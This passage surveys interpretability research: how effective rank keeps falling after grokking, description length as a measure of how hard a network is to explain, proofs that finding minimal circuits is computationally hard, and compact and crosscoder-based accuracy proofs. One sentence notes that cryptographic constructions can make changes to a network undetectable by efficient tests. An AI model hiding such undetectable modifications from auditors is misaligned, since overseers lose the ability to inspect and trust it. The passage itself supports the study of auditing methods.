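Networks trained on modular arithmetic often memorise the training examples first and only much later begin to solve new ones, a change known as grokking. Researchers often measure a network's effective rank at that moment. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, reports that the effective rank of the embedding (the matrix that turns each number into an activation) kept falling for at least 10,000 more training steps. At the moment of generalisation, it was three to five times its final value in feed-forward networks and typically 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value in transformers.

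Measuring effective rank too early can hide large differences between networks. Truong trained feed-forward networks with different limits on the size of their weights. When two of them began to generalise, their effective ranks were about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the first was still at about 42, while the second had fallen to about 12. The first had only partly learned to generalise, so the early measurement also did not distinguish a partial solution from a full one. Truong found that participation ratio and stable rank, like effective rank, peaked early.

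The delay depends on details of the architecture. In one transformer, 87% of the fall in effective rank had happened by the time the network generalised. Adding layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations, reduced this share to 25%.

Truong did not measure how hard the networks were to explain, so it is unknown whether the lower final rank made them easier to audit. But a network's spectrum can keep changing a great deal after the network has learned to answer correctly. If an auditor finds that two models differ in rank, the difference may therefore reflect how long each trained after learning the task.

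### What "fundamentally harder" could mean

A loose bound may only mean that nobody has found a good proof yet. To claim that one network is fundamentally harder to explain than another, we need a measure that does not depend on the skill of the people explaining it. Description length is the natural candidate:

description length = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its mistakes

For a network that picks the largest of four numbers, a table of its answers to all 16.8 million inputs takes about 100 million bits. The rule "output the largest number" takes perhaps a hundred bits, but a network with 99.92% accuracy gives a wrong answer on about 13,400 inputs. Listing those inputs and the wrong answers takes about 240,000 bits, so nearly all of the description is about the mistakes. Finding a pattern in them could shorten it a great deal. An explanation of the mechanism would be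 longer than this description of behaviour, because it would also have to account for the network's activations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a similar trade-off to define an explanation that is hard to vary. They subtract an explanation's complexity from the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observations. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this score. When complexity is measured in bits, the condition is that no small edit shortens the total description.

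Most possible sets of weights have no short description, because there are fewer short descriptions than long strings of bits. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by 11 bits or more. Trained networks are far from typical strings, but nobody can calculate the shortest description of a given network, and mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every string. An auditor can show that a network has a short explanation by producing one, but usually cannot show that no shorter one exists.

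A more capable network can have a shorter description than a less capable one. Describing a network that has only memorised 80% of the sums modulo 59 takes about 16,000 bits for the memorised answers alone. A network that has learned to add gets every sum right, and one line describes its behaviour. Truong cites a related experiment in which a measure based on description length rose while networks memorised and fell when they generalised.

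Greater capability can shorten an explanation when it comes from finding general rules, but knowing more independent facts must lengthen it. For example, a model that correctly answers a million unrelated yes-or-no questions needs a description of about a million bits, since no rule connects the answers.

### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Even when a short explanation exists, it may be very hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves this for feed-forward networks, where the task is to find a sufficient circuit no larger than a chosen size. A sufficient circuit gives the network's output without the other neurons.

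If the circuit has to match the network on only one given input, the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but every known method of finding one takes exponentially long in the worst case. A layer with 512 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets, too many to try. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a difference on every possible input.

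Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get arbitrarily close to its size in percentage terms. Finding small circuits is still hard even when the network has few layers, inputs and outputs, and small weights. They did not study rank, so their results don't show whether small circuits are easier to find in low-rank networks.

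It is easy to reach the more modest goal of finding a sufficient circuit with at least one essential neuron. An auditor can remove neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output for the given input first changes. The neurons present just before that step form a sufficient circuit, and the last one removed is essential to it. For 512 neurons this takes at most 512 tests. However, the circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular automatic methods succeed at this easier task, which would explain why the circuits these methods find are often unfaithful or larger than necessary.

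All these hardness results concern the worst case. To prove them, researchers construct networks in which finding a small circuit would solve a problem already known to be hard. Training may never produce such networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often give conflicting results. That evidence is weak, because the methods may be poor. Programs for other NP-complete problems often do well on practical cases, and the search for a circuit that matches the network on one input can be translated into input for those programs.

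The smallest circuit is not always the best explanation. In the modular-addition network, a few well-chosen neurons might reproduce the answer to one sum, but the formula describes what hundreds of neurons do on every sum. The first explanation would rank higher by neuron count, and the second by description length.

Difficulty can also be deliberate, since cryptographic constructions can make some changes to a network undetectable by any efficient test.

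### Extending compact proofs

Later work has used proofs to decide between competing explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams whose explanations of the same kind of network seemed valid but contradicted each other. The networks had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of rearranging four or five objects. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposed a third explanation and turned all three into proofs of a lower bound on accuracy. The new explanation gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the bounds came close to the true accuracy. The proof gave no good bound for the other networks, which could mean either that they work differently or that the proof is too crude.

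People had to write all these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the process with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. The network is a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The proof bounds the difference between the true activations and the reconstruction one layer at a time:

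error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from the layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 1, the bounds after the first four layers are 1, 3, 7 and 15. The bounds were informative for a single feed-forward layer, but worst-case errors again made them uninformative for the whole model.

Some of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron, and their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for on average 30% of a neuron's total input. By penalising the rest during training, the team raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. With one penalty setting, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer retained 63% of the performance that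 the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. This kind of concentration could make proofs shorter, but it concerns the features at each neuron, not the spectrum of the weights.

Another approach is to prove narrower claims, which apply only close to a chosen input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies facts about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for every small change to that input.
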